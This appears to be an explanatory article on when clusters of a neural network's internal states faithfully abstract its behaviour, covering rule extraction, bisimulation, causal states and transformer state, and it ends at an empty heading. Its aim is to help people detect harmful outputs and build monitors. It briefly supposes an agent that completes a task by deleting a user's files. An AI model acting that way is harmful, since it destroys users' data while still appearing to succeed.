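# When Clusters of a Neural Network's Internal States Are a Faithful Abstraction of Its Behaviour

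## From activations to a small machine: the background

A neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time carries information from each step to the next in a vector of numbers, its activations. The vector at a given step is the network's *internal state*. To learn what such a network does, researchers often record thousands of internal states, sort them into a few groups, and count how often one group follows another. The groups and the transitions between them form a small machine, which researchers often present as an account of how the network works. This account is sometimes correct, but it needs separate evidence, because the sorting usually considers only where the vectors lie, and two vectors that lie close together can lead to quite different behaviour.

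The practice, usually called rule extraction, is older than deep learning. Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes it as the search for models, typically finite state machines, that mimic a network "to a satisfactory degree" while being more transparent. The difficulty is deciding how closely the model must mimic the network, and in what respects. This has become more pressing because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

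### The internal state and how it changes

A recurrent network computes each internal state from the previous one and the current input. In the simplest standard design, the Elman network, the rule is

hₜ = g(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b),  yₜ = f(O hₜ)

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the internal state and yₜ is the output. Training sets the weights in the matrices W, U and O and in the vector b. The function g squashes each number separately (tanh, for instance, squeezes everything into the range from −1 to 1), and f turns the state into an output such as a class or a set of probabilities.

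A single neuron can show why we might expect a network's states to form groups. Suppose its state is h = tanh(2x + 2h′), where x is the current input and h′ is the previous state. The state starts at 0, and the inputs are a string of 0s and 1s. The state stays at 0 until the first 1 arrives, which moves it to about 0.964. After that, it never falls below 0.957, whatever the later inputs are. The recorded states therefore lie either at 0 or in a narrow band just under 1, and these two groups can be read as "no 1 so far" and "a 1 has appeared".

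In other designs, it is less clear what counts as the state. The LSTM, a recurrent network built to retain information for longer, keeps two vectors, which Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) join end to end in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. The transformers behind today's language models keep a growing collection of vectors rather than overwriting a single one at each step, so researchers have to choose what to record.

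### From recordings to a machine

Assembling the small machine takes four steps, and each involves a choice.

The first step is to run the network on a sample of sequences and store the internal state after every item. Any state that no sequence in the sample reaches will be missing from the later steps. Muškardin and colleagues ran 2,000 strings through each of their networks and got roughly 10,000 different state vectors.

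The *abstraction map*, written φ, sends each internal state to one of finitely many groups. We can build it, for example, by cutting the space into a grid or by using k-means, which splits the points into k groups so as to minimise the total squared distance from points to their group centres. For the one-neuron network, a cut at 0.5 would be enough.

Then the researcher replaces every recorded state by its group and counts. If the runs visit group i and move on N(i) times, and N(i, j) of those moves lead to group j, the estimated chance of going from i to j is

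P̂(j | i) = N(i, j) / N(i).

If 150 of a group's 200 recorded departures go to group 2, its transition probability to group 2 is 0.75. When the network takes input, the researcher counts transitions separately for each input symbol, because the same state may lead to different next states on a 0 and on a 1.

Last, each group gets an output and any *labels*, which are properties of a state that the abstraction must preserve, such as "harmful output". The result is the *abstract model*, whose states are the groups and whose transitions are the estimated ones.

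P̂(j | i) is an average over the members of group i that the runs visited, weighted by how often they visited each one. Suppose a group contains two internal states, one that always leads to group 2 and one that always leads to group 3, and the runs visit them equally often. The abstract model will then give each move a probability of one half, which is wrong for both states even if the counts are accurate. Bisimulation, the strictest standard for a grouping, prevents this by letting states share a group only if they have the same labels or rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.

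### The vocabulary of small machines

The oldest kind of small machine in this field is the *finite automaton*. It has a finite set of states, including one start state and a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string. A two-state automaton that moves to its accepting state on the first 1 and stays there computes the same function as the one-neuron network. A Moore machine is similar, but it assigns an output to each state instead of marking the state as accepting or not.

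Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines a sequential machine as an alphabet, a set of states, a starting state, a transition function and an output function. Both automata and recurrent networks fit this definition, but an automaton has a finite set of states, while a network's states form a space of real-valued vectors. An abstraction map is meant to take the network's states to a finite set while preserving the network's behaviour.

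A *Markov chain* replaces the fixed rule with probabilities, and the next state depends only on the present one. For example, two probabilities fully specify the chain for a workshop machine that is either working or broken. If the machine works today, it breaks overnight with probability 0.1. If it is broken, a mechanic repairs it by morning with probability 0.5.

A *Markov decision process* adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. In each state someone picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state and the *reward*, a number that measures how good that step was. The workshop's owner might choose each morning between running the machine and servicing it, and earn a reward of 1 for each day it runs. A *policy* is a rule for picking the action in each state, such as "always try to run the machine". Once the owner settles on a policy, no choices remain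 and the decision process becomes a Markov chain with rewards.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number below 1 by which each later step counts for less, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size. With γ = 0.9, a running day two days from now is worth 0.81 of one today. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all discounted rewards from that state on. For the owner who always tries to run the machine,

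V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(working) + 0.1 V(broken)]
V(broken) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(working) + 0.5 V(broken)]

and solving the pair gives about 8.59 for a working machine and 7.03 for a broken one. A machine that never broke would be worth 10.

The last term is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions p and q over a finite set of states, it equals half the sum of |p(s) − q(s)| over all states s. If a working machine has a 0.9 chance of working tomorrow and a 0.1 chance of being broken, and a broken machine has a 0.5 chance of each, the distance between the two distributions is 0.4.

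Most of this comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. It carries over to reading a network if we replace actions with input symbols and reward with any number that the small machine should get right. For example, if every harmful output counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the value of an internal state is the expected discounted count of harmful outputs still to come.

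### Early extraction and Kolen's warning

Researchers began extracting automata from recurrent networks around 1990. Later work most often refers back to the method in Omlin and Giles (1996), *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s according to a hidden rule, such as "no three 0s in a row". When they plotted the activations, they saw clumps, and they proposed that the clumps correspond to the states of an automaton the network has learned.

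Their procedure divides the range of each neuron into q equal intervals. With N neurons that makes qᴺ cells, or 6,561 for eight neurons and q = 3, though the algorithm visits only a fraction of them. It starts from the network's initial state and tries every input symbol. If the network lands in a new cell, that cell becomes a new state of the automaton; otherwise the algorithm only adds a transition to the existing state. The transitions are deterministic, so the algorithm keeps no counts, and the first vector to reach a cell represents any that fall there later. A textbook procedure then merges automaton states that no future input could distinguish. This merging is sound, but it cannot split a cell that holds two behaviours.

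Different values of q can give different automata, and several may be consistent, meaning that they classify every training string correctly. Omlin and Giles recommended choosing the smallest consistent automaton, and tested this on 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state automaton. On random strings of length 1,000, the smallest consistent automata misclassified 0.02% on average. The other consistent automata misclassified 4.41%, so fitting the training strings perfectly did not guarantee a low error rate on the test strings. The networks themselves misclassified 4.59%.

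This result suited Omlin and Giles, because they wanted the hidden rule and the extracted automaton was closer to it than the network was. The network is wrong on 4.59% of strings and the automaton on almost none, so the two must disagree on about 4.5% of strings, and nearly all of those disagreements are the network's mistakes. The automaton is therefore less useful to someone who wants to understand the network, because it leaves out the mistakes an auditor would be looking for. Omlin and Giles attribute the mistakes to the network's internal representation becoming less stable as strings grow longer, which an automaton cannot show because its states cannot drift.

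Kolen had already attacked the approach in 1993 in *Fool's Gold*, a reply to the first wave of extraction work. Kolen started from the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead groups states that are near each other. In a network that feeds its state back into itself, nearby states can later produce different outputs, because a small difference between them may grow.

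The one-neuron network is a small example of this. Its "no 1 so far" state is exactly 0. If that state is changed to 0.001 and the network then reads only 0s, the state roughly doubles at each step. After a dozen steps or so, it enters the band that was supposed to mean "a 1 has appeared". Still, any sensible clustering would have put 0 and 0.001 in the same cluster.

Kolen's demonstration used a network of three neurons with two possible outputs, A and B. A thousand starting states, all within a ball of radius 0.01, gave the same output at first. By the seventeenth step some were producing A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network's states ever occupy. The network received no input that could explain the difference. This property is called sensitivity to initial conditions. In a network that has it, the states in any cell eventually scatter,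 so a finer partition only delays the problem. An observer who sees only the cells will record apparently random behaviour in a deterministic system. Kolen thought it was probably intractable to distinguish a small machine with random transitions from a large deterministic one.

A second argument was that a system's apparent complexity can come from how an observer partitions its states. In the example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each speed of rotation gives runs of "right" and runs of "left" whose lengths differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of many speeds together form a context-free language, which a finite automaton cannot recognise but a machine with a simple stack for counting can. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive,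 which is a harder class still.

Kolen constructed his three-neuron network as an example, so it doesn't show how often training produces such dynamics. Omlin and Giles reported that clusters tend to be well separated in networks that have learned their rule well, which is some evidence that the problem is often less severe in trained networks. Probabilistic transitions help a little, since a Markov chain can represent a cluster whose members move to different clusters. But the chain's probabilities then stand for uncertainty about where in the cluster the network is. In the network, that position carries over from step to step, while the chain makes a fresh random draw each time. The objection matters when the network itself is in use, though Kolen allowed that it need not matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network.

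Some researchers responded by changing the network. Das and Mozer, in *Finite State Machine Induction*, agreed that continuous dynamics match discrete machines poorly, and built a clustering step into training so that discrete states would form as the network learned. Their method does not help with a network that is already trained. Others left the networks unchanged and tried different clustering methods. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, list hierarchical, k-means and fuzzy clustering alongside the equal-interval grid. No one thoroughly checked the underlying assumption on modern architectures until Muškardin and colleagues named it the clustering hypothesis and set out to test it.

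Marzouk and de la Higuera studied recurrent language models with one hidden layer and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network and a given probabilistic automaton assign the same weight to every string. A small machine can still match a particular network exactly, and someone may be able to prove that it does. But because no test works for all such networks, most practical work looks for approximate agreement and relies on evidence from a finite number of runs.

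### A five-state example

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two neurons, so each internal state is a point in the plane, and in the long run the network visits only five of these points.

| State | Position | Output | Next state | Long-run share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | a | B1 or B2 with probability 0.499 each, D with probability 0.002 | 0.4995 |
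| B1 | (4, 0) | b | A | 0.24925 |
| B2 | (4, 2) | b | A | 0.24925 |
| D | (0, 1) | a | F | 0.001 |
| F | (2, 5) | x | A | 0.001 |

The output x is the harmful one, and F is labelled "harmful output". The probabilities in A's row represent the input the network reads at that point. Inputs arrive at fixed rates, so the whole system is a Markov chain. Almost every trip from A back to A goes through B1 or B2 and takes two steps, but two in a thousand go through D and F and take three. The average trip therefore takes 2.002 steps, so A's share is 1/2.002, or 0.4995. The other shares are calculated in the same way, with those for D and F rounded.

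D gives the same harmless output as A and sits right beside it. It is also the only way to reach F.

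## Deciding which behaviour the groups must preserve

A and D both output a, so they can share a group if the small machine only has to give the right output at the current step. But the probability of a harmful output at the next step is 0 from A and 1 from D, so they need separate groups if the machine also has to get that probability right. Every grouping discards some differences between states, so a researcher has to decide which differences matter before clustering.

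Bisimulation is the strictest of the standard answers. Weaker criteria allow smaller machines, but each of them gives up some of the network's behaviour.

### Bisimulation

Take a Markov chain first. Write P(s, G) for the probability that state s moves to any member of group G at the next step. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same group meet two conditions:

- s and s′ have the same output and the same labels;
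- P(s, G) = P(s′, G) for every group G.

The second condition is older than the name. Kemeny and Snell called it lumpability in their 1960 textbook on finite Markov chains. When it holds, the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain, wherever the original chain starts. Larsen and Skou introduced a probabilistic bisimulation in 1989 for processes that an experimenter tests from outside, and Givan, Dean and Greig gave the standard version for decision processes in 2003. There, s and s′ must satisfy, for every action a and every group G,

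R(s, a) = R(s′, a)  and  P(s, a, G) = P(s′, a, G).

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, use the example of a robot that washes dishes. Two views of the kitchen that differ only in the wallpaper can belong to the same group, because the wallpaper affects neither the reward nor where the dishes end up. For a neural network, outputs and labels take the place of the reward.

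Both conditions concern a single step, but together they constrain every later step, because two states in a group have the same chance of reaching each group next, and the same holds for the states they reach. Bisimilar states therefore give every sequence of outputs the same probability. They also have the same value, provided the policy is the same for all members of a group. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) lists both properties, as trace equivalence and value equivalence.

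Bisimulation also removes the problem with averages. If all members of a group have the same probability of moving to group j, the average doesn't depend on how often the runs visited each member, so the abstract model stays correct on new sequences that visit the members in different proportions.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the two conditions as reward prediction, where the group and the action are enough to predict the reward, and self-prediction, where they are enough to predict the next group. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) proves that a grouping that meets both conditions also preserves the distribution of the next observation. But a grouping can preserve that distribution without meeting both conditions, because two states may agree on the next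 observation and differ on the one after. A small machine could therefore predict a language model's next word perfectly and still be wrong about the rest of the sentence.

### Finding the groups by refinement

If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm called partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation, which is the one with the fewest groups. It starts with groups that are too large and splits them only when it has to:

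1. Put two states in the same group if they have the same output and labels (in a decision process, the same reward for every action).
2. For each state, add up the probability of moving to each current group, separately for each input symbol if there are any.
3. Split every group whose members have different totals.
4. Return to step 2 with the new groups, and stop when a pass splits nothing.

In the five-state example, the first step gives {A, D}, {B1, B2} and {F}. The totals are then:

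| State | To {A, D} | To {B1, B2} | To {F} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only D moves to F, so A and D separate. B1 and B2 have identical rows, so they stay together. On the second pass, only {B1, B2} still has more than one member, and both members always move to A, so the algorithm stops at {A}, {B1, B2}, {D}, {F}. The resulting machine goes from A to {B1, B2} with probability 0.998 and to D with probability 0.002. Its other transitions all have probability 1.

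The result is the coarsest bisimulation because the algorithm never separates two states that some bisimulation would keep together. In their lecture course *Concurrency Theory*, Noll and Thiemann (2025) express the same idea for non-probabilistic processes by characterising bisimilarity as a greatest fixed point, the largest relation that the splitting rule leaves unchanged.

D ends up alone, even though its own output is harmless, because refinement carries the label on F backwards one step per pass. If a state is k steps away from a harmful output, k passes are enough to separate it from any state that can never lead to harm. The researcher only has to label the harmful outputs, and the algorithm finds the states that lead to them.

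The algorithm needs a finite set of states and their exact probabilities. A researcher with recorded activations has only estimates, and two estimates are rarely exactly equal, so exact refinement would put nearly every recorded state in its own group. In practice, the groups have to meet a looser standard, approximate bisimulation, which allows differences up to a stated size.

### What weaker criteria give up

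Even the coarsest bisimulation may have too many groups to read. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the alternatives into five criteria, which the same three researchers summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From strictest to loosest, a grouping can preserve:

- the rewards and the transitions between groups, which they call model-irrelevance;
- the value of each action under every policy;
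- the value of each action, assuming the best possible choices afterwards;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action only.

A small example shows what information is lost each time the criterion is relaxed. Let γ = 0.9, and let s₀ be a state with two actions. The left action gives a reward of 9, the right action gives a reward of 5, and either one ends the process. The table lists four other states and the strictest criterion that allows each to be grouped with s₀.

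| State | Left | Right | Strictest criterion that allows the merger | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0 now, then 10 one step later | 5 | action values under every policy | when the reward arrives |
| s₂ | 0 now, then a choice between 10 and 0 | 5 | optimal action values | the cost of a bad choice later |
| s₃ | 9 | −100 | best action and its value | how bad the other action is |
| s₄ | 1 | 0 | best action only | how much either action is worth |

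The left action in s₁ is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as in s₀, and no later decision can change that. In s₂ it is worth 9 only if the agent later chooses the reward of 10.

Walsh and colleagues report that a policy that is optimal in the abstract model is also optimal in the original under any of the first four criteria, but may not be under the last. Suppose an earlier state has a move to s₀ with no reward and a move to s₄ with a reward of 1. The first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the second 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If s₀ and s₄ share a group, both moves lead to the same abstract state, so a planner using the abstract model chooses the worse move, to s₄, for its reward of 1.

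The same pattern held in a grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal action values required both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value required only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone required only one coordinate. That last grouping was the most compact, but planning with it gave a suboptimal policy.

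These criteria suit a planner trying to act well, whereas a network's inputs usually come from users with their own aims. Optimal values are still useful in safety work. If each harmful output earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy is the most damaging way to choose the network's inputs, and its value is the expected discounted harm from a perfect attacker. A grouping that preserves the best action and its value therefore preserves the worst case, but it can merge a state where only the attack causes harm with one where an ordinary input does too. A grouping that preserves only the best action can merge a state where the attack nearly always succeeds with one where it nearly always fails.

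### Whether model-irrelevance is bisimulation

Two recent papers appear to disagree about the top of this hierarchy. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri prove that model irrelevance and bisimulation give the same groupings. A NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, states that "while model irrelevance implies bisimulation, the converse does not hold", and that bisimulation gives coarser abstractions.

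An abstraction map φ is model-irrelevant if any two states with φ(s) = φ(s′) have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Givan, Dean and Greig's bisimulation is an equivalence relation that imposes the same two conditions on related states. Each map corresponds to an equivalence relation ("in the same group") and vice versa, so the two definitions are equivalent. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues said so in 2019, and *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses both names for a single definition.

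The workshop paper, however, describes bisimulation as a metric-based approach, which suggests the minimal bisimulation, the one with the fewest groups. A bisimulation distance is zero when two states are bisimilar, meaning that at least one bisimulation puts them in the same group. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) notes that the pairs at distance zero under the standard distance form the minimal bisimulation. States that share a group under a model-irrelevant map are always bisimilar, but the map need not be minimal, so it can keep bisimilar states apart. In the five-state example, a map that gives each state its own group is trivially model-irrelevant, yet it separates B1 from B2, which are bisimilar.

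This is probably what the workshop paper means, and if so the two papers are compatible. If it means instead that a grouping can satisfy Givan, Dean and Greig's conditions and still violate model-irrelevance, the proof by Zhang, Luo and Baltieri shows that it is wrong. The workshop paper's main results are about a separate question: how much reward a planner loses by taking a policy from an approximate bisimulation back to the original process. It bounds the loss for two ways of doing this, and the more careful way has the better bound and did better in experiments. An exact grouping of a network's states may still have more groups than it needs, which makes the resulting machine harder to read but no less correct.

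### Grouping histories instead of states

Researchers can also define equivalence without using the network's internal states, by considering only the sequence so far and what may follow it. The classical version is Myhill-Nerode equivalence, which applies to a rule that accepts some strings and rejects others. Two prefixes are equivalent if, for every continuation, including the empty one, the rule accepts both resulting strings or rejects both. A finite automaton can implement the rule if and only if the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the classes are then the states of the smallest such automaton.

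Omlin and Giles's rule "no three 0s in a row" sorts strings into four classes: those that already contain three 0s in a row and, among the rest, those that end in a 1 or are empty, those that end in exactly one 0, and those that end in exactly two. The strings 10 and 00 are both acceptable, but adding a 0 separates them, because 100 is acceptable and 000 is not. Kolen used this definition of a state, in which two strings share a state only if no continuation separates them, to argue against clustering.

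For random processes, the counterpart is the *causal state*, a group of histories that give the same probabilities for everything that comes afterwards. Causal states are the smallest set of groups that predicts the future as well as the full history does. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues approximate them with recurrent networks trained to predict the next observation, and argue that they form the coarsest bisimulation of the environment.

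The "future" here starts after the current output. In the five-state example, a history that ends in b and one that ends in x have the same future, since both continue from A. So there are three causal states, {A}, {D} and {B1, B2, F}. The harmful state has no group of its own, so an auditor who looks for a harmful group in such a machine won't find one. The model still predicts the harmful output correctly, because it attaches outputs to transitions, and x is attached to the transition out of D.

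Output histories can also hide a difference between internal states. Suppose a network outputs c and then either d or e, with equal chances. In one version, the choice between d and e is made before c is output and is stored in the internal state. In another, it is made after c. Both versions produce the same output sequences with the same probabilities, so no test on outputs alone can separate them. Bisimulation does, because in the first version each state that outputs c can lead to only one of the two letters. If e is harmful, a monitor that reads internal states could stop the first version a step earlier, but only if its groups separate the states that lead to d from those that lead to e.

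Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, relaxes the requirement in another way, by limiting the agent. The agent observes only part of its environment and is a controller with at most m memory nodes that runs for T steps. Two histories belong to the same group if every such controller would see the same distribution of observations after either one. Nixon proves that, for any fixed family of controllers, there is a unique smallest model that preserves these distributions. If the controllers can also use different rules at different time steps, the model gives the exact expected return for any objective that depends only on observations and actions.

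Exactness isn't guaranteed for rewards that depend on the hidden state. Nixon bounds the error for these rewards by L × T × ε, where ε is the largest distance between histories in a group and L measures how fast the reward can change as the predicted observations change. In a standard test problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and loses 100 points for opening the wrong one. L can be as high as 110 there, and the bound allows every possible value.

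Larger controllers can separate histories that smaller ones cannot. If the controllers represent attackers, setting their size, m, too low therefore merges situations that a more capable attacker could exploit.

### One fixed policy, or only the outcome

Bisimulation for a decision process requires states in the same group to agree on every action, including actions nobody takes. Castro's 2020 version fixes a policy and requires only that the average rewards and transitions under that policy agree. For a network, this means fixing how often each input arrives. The five-state example already does this, since the probabilities in A's row are averages over the inputs.

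This can leave far fewer groups, but they are reliable only for the inputs they were built on. Suppose the network also accepts an input z that never occurs in the recorded runs and moves B1 to A but B2 to F. Under the recorded inputs, B1 and B2 are still bisimilar and the four-group machine is exact. Given z, the machine predicts a move to A from either state, which is right for B1 but wrong for B2, where it fails to predict the harmful output. A researcher who expects unusual or hostile inputs should therefore include them in the runs and count transitions separately for each input, as in ordinary bisimulation.

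An even weaker requirement is to preserve only the total reward under the fixed policy. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the coarsest bisimulation always satisfies a criterion of this type, and suggests that the criterion allows far fewer groups than bisimulation when there is only one policy. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri point out that differences in immediate and future reward can cancel in the total. Such a grouping may therefore predict how much harm to expect but not when.

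A language-model agent normally receives the full history of its task at every step. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replaced this history with a short state that a small program updates. They counted the state as sufficient if the same agent still succeeded about as often. In two text-based simulated environments, the short state cut the agent's average input by up to 71% in one and up to 57% in the other. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so they detected no systematic difference.

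They compare this criterion with two stricter ones. Behaviour matching adds up, over all steps, the expected total variation distance between the actions the agent would take with the short state and with the full history. Performance matching limits the difference in success rate in either direction, whereas their own criterion limits only a fall. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they prove that

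fall in success ≤ size of the difference in success ≤ behaviour mismatch.

An abstraction that keeps the behaviour close therefore keeps the success rate close, but the reverse doesn't follow. An agent might solve 80 of 100 tasks with either kind of state but use different methods, one of which deletes a user's files. Preserving only the success rate makes sense for Chittepu and colleagues, who want a cheaper agent that still works, but it is too weak a criterion for explaining what an existing agent does.

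### What the labels leave out

Even an exact bisimulation preserves only what its labels, outputs and rewards can express. The same limit appears in logic. *A meta-modal logic for bisimulations* (Burrieza, Soler-Toscano and Yuste-Ginel, 2025) explains that bisimilar models satisfy the same formulas. But a formula can mention only properties that the vocabulary has a symbol for, so if there is no symbol for "harmful", two models can agree on every formula and still differ in how much harm they do.

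In the five-state example, removing the label from F changes nothing because F's output x already distinguishes it. Real harm is often harder to spot, since the same command can be routine on one file and destructive on another. To model this, we can change F's output to b, the same as B1 and B2, so that only the label marks the harm. Refinement with the label still ends at the same four groups.

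Without the label, the algorithm starts from {A, D} and {B1, B2, F}. A moves to the second group with probability 0.998 and D with probability 1, so A and D separate. B1, B2 and F all move to A with probability 1, so they stay together. The algorithm stops at {A}, {D}, {B1, B2, F}. These are the same groups that the causal states gave, but the transition out of D now carries an ordinary b. The grouping is a perfect bisimulation and the machine predicts every output with exactly the right probability, yet the harmful state shares a group with two harmless ones.

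Removing the label also makes the separation of A from D fragile. The total variation distance between their distributions over the initial groups falls from 1, the maximum, to 0.002. Any method that ignores differences that small would merge A with D as well, and the two remaining groups would show neither the harm nor the only path to it. With no labels or outputs at all, all five states form one group, which is also an exact bisimulation.

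More theory can't make up for an observation that doesn't record a harm. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri prove general results about which properties carry over between a system and its abstraction. In their example of a safety property, a state is safe if its observation is safe and every state that can follow it is also safe. This definition relies on a rule that sorts observations into safe and unsafe, and no such rule can detect a harm that the observation leaves out.

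Combining usefulness and harm into a single reward can also hide harm. If the reward is usefulness minus harm, a state with usefulness 1 and harm 1 has the same reward as a state with neither, and a bisimulation may merge the two if their futures match. Keeping harm as a separate label is safer. Adding a label can only split the groups of the coarsest bisimulation, so a researcher who is unsure whether a distinction matters can include it and at worst get a larger machine.

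## Choosing which internal state to group

An abstraction map is a function of the recorded vector, so it cannot separate two states whose recorded vectors are equal. Suppose a researcher records only the first neuron of the five-state example. A and D both appear as 0, so every clustering method will put them in the same group. The abstract model then gives both a 0.002 chance of moving to F at the next step, although only D ever goes there. More data or a better algorithm would not fix this. The researcher therefore has to decide which vector to record before choosing a clustering method.

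### What makes a state complete

A vector is a complete state if it and the next input together determine both the next vector and the output (or the output's probabilities). The past can then affect later outputs only through this vector.

The full hidden state of an Elman network is complete because the network computes hₜ from hₜ₋₁ and xₜ alone. An LSTM's complete state includes both its hidden state and its cell state, so recording only one can merge situations that differ in the other.

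Transformers, by contrast, keep a vector for each position in the text, where each position holds one token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer updates it. Part of each update comes from attention, the only step that uses other positions. Every position stores a *key* and a *value* at every layer. A later position compares its own query with the stored keys and averages the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The next token's computation therefore depends on the stored keys and values of all earlier positions, and one layer's vector at the latest position need not contain all that information.

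*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* (Pakniyat, 2026) treats language models as control systems and proves that the stored keys and values of all layers form a complete state. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token never changes the vectors before it. Adding the new token's keys and values to the store therefore gives exactly the same result as processing the whole text again. Pakniyat also calls this state minimal, but the proof does not cover that. The text itself is also a complete state, since the network can recompute everything from it.

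The key-value store is much larger than one layer's vector at one position. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, each of the 12 layers stores 768 numbers for keys and 768 for values per token, which makes 18,432 numbers per token in total. A full context of 1,024 tokens takes about 18.9 million numbers, while the single vector has 768. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the store as the network's memory and the final-layer vector as a summary of the current step only.

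Some of the store may not matter in practice. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe a transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state can grow without limit. They found that deleting tokens from the store left performance on four long-text tasks nearly unchanged, in some cases when only an eighth of it remained. This shows only that the deleted tokens were not needed for those tasks.

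### Equal activations, different futures

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives a case small enough to check by hand. The text is always ACA or BCB, with equal chances, and the network has these final-layer vectors:

| Text so far | Final-layer vector | Predicted next token |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, −1) | A or B, 0.5 each |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
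| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The vectors after A and after B are equal, even though one text continues with CA and the other with CB. The network can still predict the last token correctly, because attention at the next step can access the first token. Every prediction is already as good as it can be, so next-token training gives no reason to change the vectors.

These vectors form four distinct points, so clustering them gives four groups. The group at (−1, 1) moves to each of the last two groups half the time. The resulting machine therefore generates ACA, ACB, BCA and BCB with probability 0.25 each, but the network never produces two of those strings.

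The proof shows that next-token training permits such a network, but not how often it produces one. In an experiment in the same paper, networks had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. The vector of an ordinary next-token network contained only part of the information about the path ahead, while the vector of a network trained with a special objective contained all of it. This is weak evidence about successful networks, though, because the ordinary network had failed to learn the task.

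Recording every layer at the latest position would solve the problem for ACA and BCB, since the lowest layer represents the current token. It might not solve the problem for ACCA and BCCB. The next token after both AC and BC is C, so the network can predict it without attending to the first position. One token later, it can attend directly to that position. The vectors at the second position can therefore be practically identical for AC and BC at every layer.

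Someone who controls the training can avoid this. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer alongside a small network that predicts the next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the final-layer vector contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. For a network that is already trained, fitting such a predictor and measuring its error gives a rough check. A small error is a good sign, but a large one may only mean that the predictor is too weak.

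### When no finite grouping is exact

Even a complete state may have no exact finite grouping. Suppose a network reads brackets and must recognise when all of them are closed. Three closing brackets complete the text after three open ones, but not after four. Each nesting depth therefore needs its own group, and a machine with k groups must merge at least two of the depths from 0 to k. The same problem arises when a network checks that a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. With two kinds of bracket, the number of groups grows much faster. Ten open brackets can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets.

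A real network with a limited context always has an exact finite description. Pakniyat proves that if the network drops the oldest tokens once its context is full, its text generation is a Markov chain whose states are the possible contexts. GPT-2 small has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ such states, far too many for the description to be useful.

Uncertainty about something hidden can also require infinitely many groups. The workshop machine from earlier has a 0.1 chance of breaking overnight and a 0.5 chance of repair. A clerk elsewhere cannot see the machine, only whether a delivery arrives each day. The probability of a delivery is 0.8 when the machine is working and 0.4 when it is broken. This is a *hidden Markov model*, a Markov chain whose states can be observed only through the symbols they produce.

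The clerk starts with the long-run probability that the machine works, 0.833. If a delivery arrives, Bayes' rule raises this to

0.833 × 0.8 / (0.833 × 0.8 + 0.167 × 0.4) = 0.909,

and the probability for tomorrow is 0.909 × 0.9 + 0.091 × 0.5 = 0.864. If no delivery arrives, the same calculation gives 0.75. After two days there are four possible values (0.871, 0.843, 0.771 and 0.700), and after n days there are 2ⁿ, all different. Each gives a different chance of a delivery the next day, so no two of them are bisimilar.

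A small machine can still be a good approximation. After a delivery, the clerk's probability always lies between 0.81 and 0.88, and after a day without one it lies between 0.65 and 0.78. Grouping the histories by the last observation alone gives two groups, and within each the chance of a delivery the next day varies by at most about 0.05. A researcher can therefore still use a finite grouping when no exact one exists, but has to state and measure its error.

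### Belief states inside transformers

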